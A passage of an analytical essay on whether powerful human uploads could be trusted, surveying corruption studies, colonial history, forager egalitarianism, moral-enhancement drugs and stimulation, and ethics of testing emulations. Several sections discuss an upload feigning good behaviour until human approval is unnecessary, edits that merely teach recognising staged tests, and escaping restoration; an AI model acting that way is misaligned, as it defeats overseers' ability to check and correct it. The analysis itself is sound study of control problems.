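The stakes in these experiments were tiny compared with those of what an upload might do. In the second Swiss experiment, a leader earned an extra dollar for one antisocial decision and three for the most antisocial one. A follower never lost more than $1.20 from a single decision. A student who takes $1.20 from a classmate in a money-dividing game may be quite unwilling to leave a town without heating. But the students also gave up their principles for very little, so an upload that could gain a city or a thousand years of life might be more strongly tempted.

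Larger stakes would therefore increase both the temptation and the guilt, but we can't tell from the experiments which would grow faster or whether people would get used to the guilt. The leaders made 15 decisions in one session, whereas an upload might make millions and have plenty of time to invent excuses.

Anonymity gave the leaders something close to impunity, since they didn't need to worry about their followers' revenge. But they couldn't keep their power after the game ended or use the money to gain more power, as an upload could by buying hardware for more copies. Business students with an average age of 21 may also behave differently from the people chosen for uploading.

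Even a study that found no wrongdoing would not be enough to reassure humans. If researchers watched 300 powerful people for a year and none of them did anything seriously wrong, the true rate of serious wrongdoing could still be about 1 percent a year. When something never happens in *n* trials, its rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 divided by *n*. Showing that an upload's risk was below one in a million a year would therefore take about three million years of upload experience without serious wrongdoing. Three thousand uploads running at a thousand times human speed could accumulate that much experience in one calendar year, but if they held real power, humans would be exposed to the risk during the test.

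## Field and historical evidence on people with power over others

The students in the Swiss experiments held power for one session and could take a few dollars. Outside the laboratory, some people have held power for years without an important check on it. In two cases, researchers could compare how these people behaved with and without the check.

### Diplomats who could ignore parking fines

Until late 2002, New York police could ticket United Nations diplomats for illegal parking, but nobody could make them pay because they had diplomatic immunity. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used the city's records to study how diplomats from 149 countries behaved under this immunity. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, the diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, with fines of over $18 million.

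In October 2002, the State Department allowed the city to take the diplomatic plates off any car with three or more unpaid tickets. The table shows the average number of unpaid tickets per diplomat per year for six of the countries.

| Country | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
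| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption generally left more parking tickets unpaid. Fisman and Miguel estimate that going from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's would cut violations by about 80 percent. The pattern held after they adjusted for national income. It also held for cars that blocked fire hydrants and for tickets issued at night far from the UN, when few diplomats were probably working. But Kuwait had the worst record despite a better reputation than the average country, and Colombia and Ecuador had no unpaid tickets even though their reputations were poor.

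Diplomats from 22 countries averaged zero unpaid parking tickets, to one decimal place. A few of these countries' missions, including Turkey's, got many tickets but paid them, although nobody could have forced them to. Glaucon would have expected every diplomat to park illegally, and a simple economic theory in which people obey the law only to avoid punishment predicts the same.

Fisman and Miguel found little sign that diplomats obeyed parking rules for fear of embarrassment or a reprimand at home. They searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, hardly any of them about diplomats from the outlet's own country. Diplomats who broke the rules early in their posting didn't leave any sooner either. But the researchers accept that obeying the rules may reflect what a diplomat's country tolerates rather than his personal values. An upload's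 good behaviour could similarly depend on the society she came from, and she might stop behaving well if she no longer cared what that society thought.

Norway's perfect record is also too short to prove much. Twelve diplomats over five years is only 60 diplomat-years, so the true rate could still be as high as 5 percent a year.

Time in New York seems to have made diplomats more willing to break parking rules. Fisman and Miguel followed individuals and found that their violations rose the longer they stayed. They put the average rise at 8.4 percent for each extra month, but their table measures time in logarithms, which would make it only about 6 percent each time the length of a diplomat's stay doubled. Violations rose proportionally fastest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, though from a very low level, and almost entirely before enforcement began. This difference between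 countries was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each diplomat only with his own earlier record. Even so, it suggests that a good habit can weaken when people discover that nothing happens if they break it, and a fast upload could have centuries to discover this.

Enforcement had a larger effect than any difference between countries. After the city started taking diplomats' license plates, violations fell by more than 98 percent. Diplomats from corrupt countries still broke the rules more often than others, by about the same ratio as before, but the difference in the number of violations was much smaller. If one diplomat had collected 50 tickets a year and another 10, a 98 percent fall would leave them with 1 and 0.2. The difference between their characters would then account for less than one unpaid ticket a year, down from 40.

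This is good evidence that enforcement can produce most of the restraint people show, at least when wrongdoing is easy to see. A car parked in front of a fire hydrant is easy to spot, and New York could punish the diplomat by removing its number plate. The city had always had the power to do this but had lacked permission. If humans lost control of the hardware that uploads run on, they would have no comparable penalty to impose.

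### Mayors in their last term

Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so those in their first term have to think about the next election, while those in their second usually don't. In 2003, Brazil's government began auditing how towns chosen by public lottery had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the audits of 476 towns to compare the two groups of mayors.

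The auditors found at least one case of corruption in 79 percent of the towns. In Itapetinga, for example, the government had provided money for school lunches, and the town was supposed to invite firms to compete for the contracts. Each invitation appeared one hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother bid in time.

Corruption involved 5.5 percent of the money audited in towns with first-term mayors and 7.4 percent in towns with second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan calculate that the prospect of re-election reduced theft by 27 percent, and that the average second-term mayor stole about $55,000 more than a first-term mayor.

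The mayors weren't assigned to their terms at random, so the two groups might have differed in other ways. The researchers therefore looked at elections that a sitting mayor had narrowly won or lost, since chance probably decided many of these. The estimated difference was at least as large as before, though less precise. Second-term mayors might also have been more corrupt because they had had longer to learn how to steal. But first-term mayors who had held the office some years earlier were still less corrupt than second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan don't rule out learning, but it can't easily explain the whole difference.

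The prospect of re-election seemed to restrain mayors only from violations that voters would probably notice and care about. The researchers also counted violations that voters would probably miss or not care about, such as badly stored medicine or a contract with too few bidders where the town still got what it paid for. First-term mayors committed just as many of these as mayors who could not run again. This matters for fast uploads because they would mostly be acting where human voters couldn't see them.

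Second-term mayors had less to lose, yet more than nine tenths of the money in their towns showed no sign of corruption. Conscience may have restrained them a little, but courts could also still convict them. The difference in corruption between first and second terms was 4.9 percentage points in towns without a judge and 1.2 points in towns with one. It was nearly 10 points in towns with no local radio station or newspaper and 1.4 points in towns that had either.

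Second-term mayors stole less in towns with local media than in towns without, but first-term mayors stole about 3 points more. Ferraz and Finan explain this with a model in which some mayors are corrupt from the start. Such a mayor may behave well in his first term so that voters will re-elect him, and steal in his second. If journalists are likely to expose him anyway, he has less reason to pretend, so he steals at once and loses the election. Fewer corrupt mayors then reach a second term. Towns with and without media probably differ in other ways too, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

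If it is right, some of the first-term mayors' honesty was an act. Uploads could put on a similar act while humans still controlled their hardware. A dishonest upload would have every reason to behave well until she no longer needed human approval, so humans would learn little from her record up to then and more from Shulman's staged tests.

A later study of the same programme, *Do government audits reduce corruption*, estimates that the audits reduced corruption by 567,135 reais a year in the average town. It also found that 30 percent of the audited money had been lost to corruption. If that share applied to the 15 million reais the average town received each year, mayors would have stolen 4.5 million, and the audits would have prevented about an eighth of that. The 30 percent figure is several times the one Ferraz and Finan reported in 2011, so the comparisons between mayors are more reliable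 than any estimate of how much they stole in total.

Neither elections nor audits had an effect nearly as large as the 98 percent fall in illegal parking in New York. Embezzlement is much harder to detect than illegal parking, and a mayor who steals may never face a penalty. Elections would also be too far apart to restrain fast uploads much. If uploads outnumbered humans, even an upload who cared about re-election would mainly have to please other uploads.

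### Tasmania, the Cherokee and British India

Diplomats and mayors belonged to a legal system that could eventually restrain them. The power gap between uploads and baseline humans might be more like the one between colonial powers and the peoples they conquered. Assadi thinks self-interest usually stops the strong from seizing everything. He discusses three such conquests and argues that conquerors take more when they are much more advanced than the people they conquer, but rarely take everything even then.

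Tasmania is Assadi's main exception. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and he says its people gradually lost most of their technology. British settlers killed many of them in a short war and removed the rest to a penal colony. Assadi calls this the most plausible case in which taking everything was clearly in the conqueror's interest, and says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with.

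That last claim is doubtful. In the early 1830s, the colonial government sent George Augustus Robinson to persuade the surviving Tasmanians to leave their land, and many of them went with him to Flinders Island. In 1846, some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had made an agreement with the governor and kept their side of it. So the two sides could negotiate, but the Tasmanians had no means of making the colonists keep a promise. The Tasmanians also did not die out; their descendants still live in Tasmania.

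If the Tasmanians' problem had been that nobody could bargain with them, baseline humans could worry a little less about uploads, because uploads would speak their languages and understand their contracts. But if the problem was enforcing agreements, a shared language would help humans much less.

The Cherokee had a much stronger legal position. According to Assadi, President Jefferson encouraged Native Americans to give up hunting for modern farming, so that they would need less land and the United States could take most of it without harming them. He says this policy worked well for the Cherokee until President Jackson abandoned it and sent them to Oklahoma. He blames racist ideology and the government's inability to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. He also thinks Jackson's decision was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and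 the wars that followed were expensive.

By the late 1820s, the Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and treaties with the United States. In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia had no authority over their territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 soldiers forced the Cherokee west. Thousands died. The Cherokee had won their case under a legal order they shared with the stronger side, but they lost their land because the people who commanded the soldiers did not want to enforce the ruling.

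The removal also raises a problem for Assadi's theory that seizing one group's property frightens other owners. White Americans kept buying land and planting cotton, apparently without worrying that the government would take their farms next. They could see that the seizures followed racial lines and that their own land was safe. Even if Assadi is right that the country lost by the policy, the settlers who got the land, much like the gang in the model of seizure, did not bear most of the loss.

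Assadi cites British India as an example of restraint because the British did not confiscate all property there and some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. But this restraint did not give most Indians a say in how the country was governed, so a similar arrangement between uploads and humans would not be coexistence.

The British had practical reasons for leaving so much in Indian hands. They were very few, and they relied on Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. After the rebellion of 1857, the Crown promised to respect the rights of the Indian princes, some of whom had helped the British survive it.

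| | Legal protection | What the stronger side mainly wanted | What the weaker side lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasmania** | Promises that nobody enforced | Land for grazing | Their land and most of their people |
| **The Cherokee** | Treaties and a Supreme Court ruling | Land and gold | Their homeland and thousands of lives |
| **British India** | Treaties, and courts run by the British | Taxes, trade and soldiers | Self-government and much of their wealth |

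Ideology can't easily explain why the outcomes differed, because the stronger side believed in its own superiority in all three cases. But it may explain why so many people who respected their neighbours' property felt free to ignore these owners' rights. The size of the power gap fits Assadi's ordering fairly well. A shared legal order seems to have helped only where the stronger side had some other reason to respect it.

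What the stronger side wanted seems to explain most, though three cases can't prove much. In Tasmania and Georgia, settlers wanted land, and the people living on it were in the way. In India, the British wanted revenue and soldiers, which they could get only if Indians kept farming, trading and enlisting. This fits Cruise's emphasis on interdependence, although the British often treated even the people they needed unjustly.

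Uploads might resemble the settlers more than the British in India, because they would want land for power stations and computers and might have little use for the people already there. Good treaties would not be enough to save humans from the fate of the Cherokee unless some of the enforcers had a reason to take the humans' side.

### Foragers who kept would-be rulers down

For most of human history, people lived in small groups where everyone was vulnerable to the others. If human morality developed under those conditions, it might not work well without them.

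The anthropologist Christopher Boehm gave the best-known version of this idea in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). He argues that people have a natural desire to dominate and, like chimpanzees and gorillas, tend to form hierarchies with a bully at the top. But in mobile bands of hunter-gatherers, the people who would otherwise be at the bottom join together to keep the potential bullies down. Boehm thinks humans lived this way for thousands of generations, until about 12,000 years ago.

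In a 1993 survey of small societies, Christopher Boehm used the term "reverse dominance hierarchy" for groups whose members act together to stop anyone from dominating them. P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* reproduces long extracts from the survey. Groups usually begin with mild measures. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists criticism, ridicule, disobedience and desertion, followed by removal and even assassination.

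Boehm collected many examples of people killing a member of their own group as a last resort. Aboriginal groups in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief for making his own deals with outsiders. The !Kung of southern Africa sometimes executed extremely aggressive men. Among the Hadza of East Africa, one person could kill a bully by stealth at little risk to himself. Even in societies where killing a man normally started a blood feud with his relatives, his own clan could put him to death without anyone taking revenge.

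Boehm remarks that a whole community can do this easily when the leader has no bodyguards or loyal police force. An upload with enough copies of herself would have both. Ridicule and disobedience might still upset her, but a band could rely on them partly because everyone knew that harsher sanctions might follow.

Other anthropologists think equality can arise without anyone enforcing it. Nomads can carry few possessions, so nobody gets rich. Food is scattered, and people move from group to group, so a bully's followers can leave. Boehm replies that this doesn't explain every case, since some settled farmers and herders are just as insistent on equality. But both kinds of cause could operate at once. The distinction matters for uploads because copying and speed alone could make wealth and power unequal, and somebody would then have to create equality on purpose.

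Boehm describes his survey as based on "slim ethnographic evidence", and nobody can observe how people governed themselves 50,000 years ago. The equality he describes is often equality among men. He is fairly sure about the long history of resistance to bullies, but admits that he has "no smoking gun" for his theory that this resistance helped altruism evolve.

Recent foragers may also be a poor guide to ancient ones. Many live in deserts or dense forests, on land that farmers didn't want. On the richer Pacific coast of North America, some peoples who lived by fishing and gathering had hereditary nobles and kept slaves. Boehm's claim is about mobile bands, so these peoples don't refute it, but ancient people may have lived in both kinds of society.

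Human morality might still work among unequals even if Boehm is completely right about the past. People love sugar because their ancestors needed it, and they go on loving it when it harms them. An upload would likewise keep the evolved moral feelings of the person she was copied from, whether or not they still benefited her. But she would lose the neighbours who used to step in when those feelings failed. Boehm thinks they failed often enough that the neighbours had to stay alert, and the past 5,000 years of kings and emperors suggest that powerful people often abuse others when no one can stop them.

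### Fairness and having somewhere else to go

*Free to choose* describes a different theory, proposed by Baumard, André and Sperber, that people evolved to be fair because they could choose whom to work with. In their account, people who offered bad terms lost partners, and people who accepted such terms did worse than those who went elsewhere.

Suppose two foragers can dig up 20 kilos of roots together, and either could earn 8 kilos by working with somebody else. If one offers the other less than 8 kilos, say 5, the other walks away, and both have wasted their time. But if the second forager has nobody else to work with and would otherwise go hungry, he may have to accept 1 kilo. His outside option, meaning what he could get without this partner, protects him in the first case.

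*On the evolutionary origins of equity* adds that fair shares need not be equal. In its model, people who can choose among many partners come to divide their gains into proportional shares, with the proportions set by their opportunities elsewhere. The paper argues that rival theories, which explain fairness by empathy, spite, chance or the way populations spread out, have been tested only on equal shares, so nobody knows whether they can explain proportional ones.

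An upload would have an unusually good outside option, because she could copy herself and work with the copies. A human could turn only to other humans, and possibly some friendlier uploads. Under the theory, humans therefore have a practical reason to keep their own farms, workshops and power stations, even if uploads could run them better, because humans who can get by on their own can refuse a very bad offer.

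Proportional fairness could be a problem even if uploads kept it perfectly. If an upload does 999 parts of a job and a human does one, a proportional division of 20 kilos of food gives the human 20 grams. The human would starve even though neither of them cheated. People have other moral ideas for such cases, including charity and a right to a minimum, and uploads would need to keep those as well as their sense of fairness.

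Experiments give the partner-choice account some support. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, let people choose between partners who differed in wealth and generosity. When two partners were equally fair, people usually preferred the richer one. But they preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one, especially when wealth was likely to change. This is slightly worrying for humans, because if the advantage of uploads looked permanent, uploads might care less about being fair to humans, and humans might feel more pressure to put up with stingy uploads.

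Children seem less forgiving of a partner who slows them down. *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game* found that fairness didn't make up for inefficiency. An upload might find even the fairest human very inefficient to work with.

The evidence is also mixed on whether partner choice explains other moral intuitions. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, people played money games with partners who had given different answers to moral dilemmas. They cooperated more with partners who refused to sacrifice one person to save several. This fits the idea that we evolved to dislike such sacrifices because others avoid people who make them. But when the dilemmas were about whether to help strangers as much as one's own family and friends, people did not cooperate more with partners who favored family and friends. The researchers call this result "problematic" for the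 theory, but they don't think it rules it out.

An upload might give a human's energy to 10,000 of her own kind. The first result implies that an ordinary person who reasoned this way would lose friends and business partners, but an upload surrounded by copies who agreed with her would not.

### How far human cases can go

Diplomats, mayors and conquerors didn't get their positions at random. Mayors have to want power enough to campaign for it, and governments choose their diplomats. Fisman and Miguel considered whether corrupt countries might send their most corrupt officials to New York. They couldn't test this, but thought it unlikely to matter much because UN missions everywhere look for similar education, experience and English skills. Selection is a bigger problem with the dictators Dearnaley used as evidence. Carefully chosen uploads might behave better than any of these groups.

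Conquerors were usually strangers to the people they conquered, whereas the first uploads would be the parents, children and fellow citizens of baseline humans. Goodwill from these ties may restrain uploads somewhat. Fisman and Miguel found that diplomats whose countries received American economic aid left about half as many parking tickets unpaid as other diplomats, after allowing for their countries' corruption and income. They suggest that goodwill restrained these diplomats, although some may have worried about losing the aid. But a common home does not always restrain people with power, since the victims of Itapetinga's mayor were schoolchildren in his own town.

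The cases also leave out the most extreme form of power that uploads might have. The British in India needed Indian soldiers, and even dictators need guards, cooks and tax collectors, who could in principle refuse to work for them. This dependence has limited what rulers could do and given the people around them a chance to stop them. An upload who could fill all those jobs with copies of herself, and run her own power stations, would need nobody else's cooperation. No human has been in that position, so historians have no record of how one would behave.

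## Experiments on changing moral conduct, and whether uploads may be changed

If nobody can predict how an upload would behave once she no longer needed anyone's cooperation, engineers might try to change her before then. Philosophers use the term "moral enhancement" for changing a person's brain or mind so that they behave better. Nobody can yet edit a human mind directly, but researchers have tried to influence moral conduct with pills, nasal sprays and weak electric currents.

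### Drugs and the price of hurting a stranger

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) tested two common drugs in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*. Citalopram, an antidepressant, prolongs the action of serotonin, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other. Levodopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, raises the level of dopamine, another such chemical. The researchers gave 89 healthy adults either citalopram or a placebo, and 86 others either levodopa or a placebo.

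Each person then made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The person choosing always got the money, but in half the choices a stranger in another room would get the shocks. The shocks were mildly painful. Nobody could trace a choice to the person who made it, and the experimenters carried out one of the choices at the end.

People on the placebo wanted about 44 pence for each shock they gave the stranger and 35 pence for each one they took themselves. People on citalopram wanted 73 pence for each of the stranger's shocks and 60 pence for each of their own, and over the whole experiment they gave the stranger about 35 fewer shocks than people on the placebo did. People on levodopa didn't spare the stranger more than themselves, as people on the placebo did, and gave the stranger about ten more shocks than the placebo group.

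Crockett and colleagues describe each person's reluctance to cause harm with a number between 0 and 1, which they call *κ*. If we leave out the part of their model that deals with losses, an offer of *m* extra pounds for *s* extra shocks is worth this much to her:

(1 − *κ*) × *m* − *κ* × *s*

She accepts if the money per shock is more than *κ* ÷ (1 − *κ*). If *κ* rises from 0.3 to 0.42, her price rises from about 43 pence to about 72 pence, an increase close to the one citalopram produced. Her price becomes too high for anyone to pay only as *κ* approaches 1.

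An edit that worked like citalopram would therefore raise the sum needed to tempt an upload to harm someone, but a pound a shock would still be enough. The temptations she faced might be worth far more than that. But an edit that pushed *κ* almost to 1 might make her refuse to cut off one street's power for a minute, even to keep a hospital running.

Citalopram also raised people's reluctance to hurt themselves by about as much, so it probably made them more averse to harm in general without making them more considerate. Some evidence suggests it makes people less willing to reject an unfair offer if that would cost the other player money. An upload like this might treat humans gently but hesitate to punish other uploads who robbed humans.

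It isn't clear how the drug worked. *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions* (2021) points out that a single dose of this kind of antidepressant can lower serotonin in some parts of the brain, although doctors prescribe it to raise serotonin.

Drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) provide evidence from outside the laboratory. *Medication for Attention Deficit–Hyperactivity Disorder and Criminality* (Lichtenstein et al., 2012) used Swedish records of more than 25,000 people with ADHD to compare each person's crimes during periods on and off medication. The crime rate was 32 percent lower for men on medication and 41 percent lower for women. People may start taking medication when their lives are improving for other reasons, so the drugs may not account for the whole difference.

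These drugs mainly help people control their impulses, and probably do less to change their values. *Cultivating conscience* (2021), a paper on treating antisocial young people, lists them among existing medicines that may improve moral behaviour. But an upload who spent a subjective century planning to take over a power station would not be acting on impulse, and better concentration might help her do it.

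### Oxytocin and trust

In 2005, the economist Ernst Fehr and his colleagues reported that oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, made men more trusting. They used a game in which one player sends money to a stranger, the experimenters triple it, and the stranger decides how much to send back. Senders who had sniffed oxytocin sent more money, but strangers who had sniffed it didn't send more back.

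The second result matters more for coexistence, because baseline humans need uploads to be trustworthy, while a drug that made humans more trusting could make them easier to rob.

Even oxytocin's effect on trust proved hard to replicate. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* (2022) reports that by 2015 six studies had failed to find it. Another well-known experiment had measured trust by whether people sealed an envelope of confidential information about themselves before handing it over. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues tried twice to reproduce its large effect and couldn't (*Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, 2015).

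Fehr then helped run a much larger test of his own finding, with 677 men, which found no general effect. In *What makes us trust another person?*, the team's account of the test, Declerck, Boone and colleagues conclude that scientists don't yet understand how, why or when oxytocin works well enough to predict its effects. There was a hint that oxytocin might affect unusually distrustful men, but Kroll and colleagues tested another 211 people, combined their results with part of the larger study, and found no sign that people's initial level of trust mattered.

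In August 2026, Fehr and others reported that oxytocin did have an effect. According to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, they recruited 359 men who had scored low on a questionnaire about trust. Those who received oxytocin sent about 15 percent more money than those who received a placebo. The researchers had stated their prediction in advance, which makes a chance result less likely. Kroll's group studied far fewer distrustful men, so it may have missed a real effect. After 21 years, there is fairly good evidence that oxytocin has a modest effect on some men in a game played for small amounts of money.

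Other recent results suggest that oxytocin's effects vary between people. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men’s generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, describes a study in which oxytocin increased donations by adults who had difficult childhoods but reduced them among others. *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* (2024) attributes oxytocin's effect to guilt and shame. If so, oxytocin might have little effect on an upload who had removed those feelings.

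### Electric currents

Some researchers pass a weak current through the scalp to make the brain cells underneath slightly more or less active. Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2017), in *Increasing honesty in humans with noninvasive brain stimulation*, did this to people who rolled dice in private and could earn more by lying about the results. The researchers couldn't see the rolls, but could estimate the cheating from how far the reported results differed from chance. In the group without real stimulation, people cheated on about 37 percent of the rolls where it would pay. Stimulating an area at the front right of the brain reduced this to about 15 percent.

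This is one of the largest effects in the field, but the current didn't reduce the small number of people who cheated at every opportunity. It seemed to help only those who felt torn about cheating. In a second experiment, it didn't reduce cheating when somebody else would get the money. An upload who robbed a town for the sake of her copies might feel no conflict, so a similar treatment might not change her behavior.

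An earlier experiment, reported in *Changing Social Norm Compliance with Noninvasive Brain Stimulation* (Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr, 2013), had a more worrying result. Women were asked to share money with another player, who could punish them for sharing too little in some rounds but not in others. Making a nearby brain area more active led the women to share more when the other player could punish them, and less when she couldn't. If every round had included the threat of punishment, this change would have looked like a moral improvement. The same change would do harm in an upload that nobody could punish.

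Choy, Raine and Hamilton (2018), in *Stimulation of the Prefrontal Cortex Reduces Intentions to Commit Aggression*, gave 81 adults real or sham electrical stimulation. The next day, those who had received real stimulation said they would be less likely to commit the assaults described in two short stories. But they were no less aggressive in a behavioural task, so the stimulation may have changed only what they said.

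In their review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (2017), Darby and Pascual-Leone argue that the brain has no single moral faculty to strengthen. Moral behaviour depends on several interacting networks, so a change that improves conduct in one situation may worsen it in another.

### What copies could and could not test

Researchers could run much better experiments on uploads. Crockett and colleagues needed dozens of people in each group because people differ so much. With uploads, researchers could make two identical copies, edit one, and put both in the same situation. Any consistent difference between them would come from the edit. Researchers could test thousands of edits this way.

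Researchers could also undo a bad edit by restoring a saved state, which is impossible after brain surgery. But the upload would lose everything she had experienced since the save, and one running fast enough could lose a lifetime of experience if the researchers waited a month. The worst failure would be one that appeared after the upload had become too powerful for anyone to restore her against her will.

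The hardest problem would be knowing which edit makes a person trustworthy with great power. Suppose researchers try 10,000 edits, each on a separate copy of one upload. Ten of the edits make her trustworthy, and 100 only make her better at recognising a staged test. If the copies with those 110 edits pass every test and the rest fail, an edit whose copy passes has a 1 in 11 chance of being one that works. Repeating the tests would not improve the odds. Researchers would need to understand *why* an edit worked, and that can take a long time, as it has with oxytocin.

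### Persson and Savulescu against Harris

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu gave the best-known argument for moral enhancement in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that human moral psychology developed when people lived in small groups and had simple tools. We care most about people close to us and about the near future, and a thousand victims don't move us a thousand times as much as one. We also feel much more responsible for harm we cause than for harm we allow.

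These limits did less damage when nobody could do much harm. Harming people is usually easier than helping them. Almost any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but few of us ever have the chance to save that many lives at once. Technology widens this difference, to the point where a small group with a biological weapon might kill millions. Persson and Savulescu conclude that our morality has to improve to match our power. They want more moral education, but doubt it will be enough and think we should also look for safe biological methods.

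Their argument is about ordinary humans with dangerous technology, but it applies more directly to uploads, whose power would be part of what they are. A government can lock up a biological weapon without restraining its owner, but taking away an upload's speed or copies would be closer to restraining the person.

John Harris replied to their earlier papers in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans able to stand, "though free to fall". Harris thinks there is no virtue in doing what you can't avoid doing, so a drug that made wrongdoing impossible would destroy something valuable. He also doubts that engineers could remove a bad feeling without also removing good judgement, since hatred of an atrocity may be appropriate. He would rather improve people's reasoning, through education and perhaps drugs that help them think.

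Persson and Savulescu answer that a morally enhanced person can be just as free as someone who is naturally kind. They think women are on average more altruistic than men, yet nobody concludes that women are less free. In a later paper, they imagine a "God Machine" that reads everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind, without her noticing, only when she is about to do something terrible, such as commit murder. They accept that the machine would take away her freedom to murder, but think saving lives could be worth that loss.

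Harris's objection is strong against the God Machine but much weaker against a modest edit. If an edit made an upload's serious lapses a thousand times rarer, she could still do wrong, and would have reasons for refusing to. Many decent people already find murder almost unthinkable, yet they still act freely. Harris's own remedy, faster and cleverer thinking, also fits uploads poorly, because it is much of what would make them dangerous, and a dishonest upload could use it to cheat more effectively.

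He is more persuasive about judgement. An upload who could never feel angry might be safe to live beside but useless as a police officer.

### Whether anyone should want to be a moral saint

Dearnaley would entrust great power only to something like an angel. But in *Moral Saints* (1982), the philosopher Susan Wolf asked whether we should want people to be moral saints, whose every action is as morally good as possible. She says she is glad that neither she nor the people she loves are like that.

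Wolf's saint has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve her backhand, since she could always be helping somebody instead. She can't enjoy a cruel joke, however funny. Wolf imagines one saint who gladly gives these things up because she only wants others to be happy, and another who still wants them but sacrifices them to duty. Wolf finds the first one's life oddly empty, and suspects the second of self-hatred or fear. She thinks people can be wonderful without being perfectly moral, and that it is reasonable to want to be like them.

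Wolf's argument gives uploads a good reason to refuse an edit that would turn them into saints. Humans who feared for their lives might accept a world of dull uploads, but they don't need that edit, because they need uploads to be dependable rather than selfless. For example, an upload who played the oboe all day could still respect her neighbours' property.

### How making a mind safe can wrong it

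*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes what the search for a safe edit might involve. In its example, a fictional company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company repeatedly tricks Emma into thinking she has escaped, and gives her false opportunities to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, the company erases her memory, changes her and tries again. It uses stress and fear to drive out unwanted thoughts, and tests whether betrayal or grief would make her dangerous. It also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her values.

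Bradley and Saad find ten kinds of wrong in this: creating Emma for such a purpose, destroying copies, causing suffering, deceiving, brainwashing, spying, exploiting her work, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her a political voice. They think anyone trying to make an emulation safe would have to avoid or justify each of these, though they don't claim that the process must involve all ten or that an ethical method is impossible. They also suggest that doubts about whether Emma is conscious do little to excuse the company. They consider it reasonable to put the chance that she is conscious and has moral interests at 50 percent or more, and think even a 1 percent chance would require the company to justify itself.

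The company can't easily claim self-defence, since it created the danger and most of the copies it destroys have never threatened anyone. It also can't make up for the harm by giving the finished Emma a pleasant life, because the deleted copies gain nothing from a later copy's happiness. An upload who thought of her copies as herself, as some of Shulman's philosophers might, could dispute that last point, but one who feared deletion would not.

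Emma can't agree to the process that gives her the ability to agree, because she starts out as an incoherent average of many minds. But a person could agree to the tests before she was scanned and uploaded, and each copy would remember agreeing. Patients in drug trials similarly agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo.

But a copy who remembered agreeing to staged tests would suspect every tempting opportunity was a test. To get an honest result, researchers would have to erase the memory, and the copy would then not know she had agreed to anything. Patients can also leave a trial whenever they like. A copy who didn't know she was in one could not ask to leave, and if she learned the truth and asked, the researchers might have nowhere safe to let her go.

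### An edit imposed, required or chosen

Humans could impose an edit on uploads, require one as a condition of uploading, or leave uploads to constrain themselves. The table gives rough answers to three questions about each option.

| | Is it consensual? | Can others verify it? | Does it survive competition with unedited uploads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imposed by humans** | No | Partly, while humans control the hardware | Only if humans control every upload |
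| **Required as the price** | Partly, depending on the alternative | At the scan, but less easily afterwards | Yes, if only edited uploads may use the new abilities |
| **Chosen by the upload** | Yes, though she may later object | Only if inspectors can find all her copies | Only if other people reward it |

Persson and Savulescu argued in a 2008 paper that safe moral enhancements should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who most needed them would be the least likely to volunteer. This is a reason for imposing edits, but whoever chose them would be an ordinary human with the moral limits the paper describes, and might be tempted to make the upload more obedient to her as well.

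Bradley and Saad doubt that an edited upload's sincere thanks to the engineers would count as consent, because the edit would have produced the gratitude. They discuss an imaginary space probe from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, which is conscious and designed to take ecstatic pleasure in diving into the sun for science. Even if building such a probe were acceptable, editing an upload would replace wishes it already had.

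Imposed edits could also create enemies. In a comment on *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues that an advanced society has to be fairly equal, because it can't risk having even a few bitter people with the skill to sabotage it. Uploads who had escaped the edit would have the skill and a grievance. If one country edited its uploads while another didn't, the first might feel forced to stop. Bradley and Saad call this kind of reasoning self-fulfilling, since competitors race only because each expects the others to behave badly.

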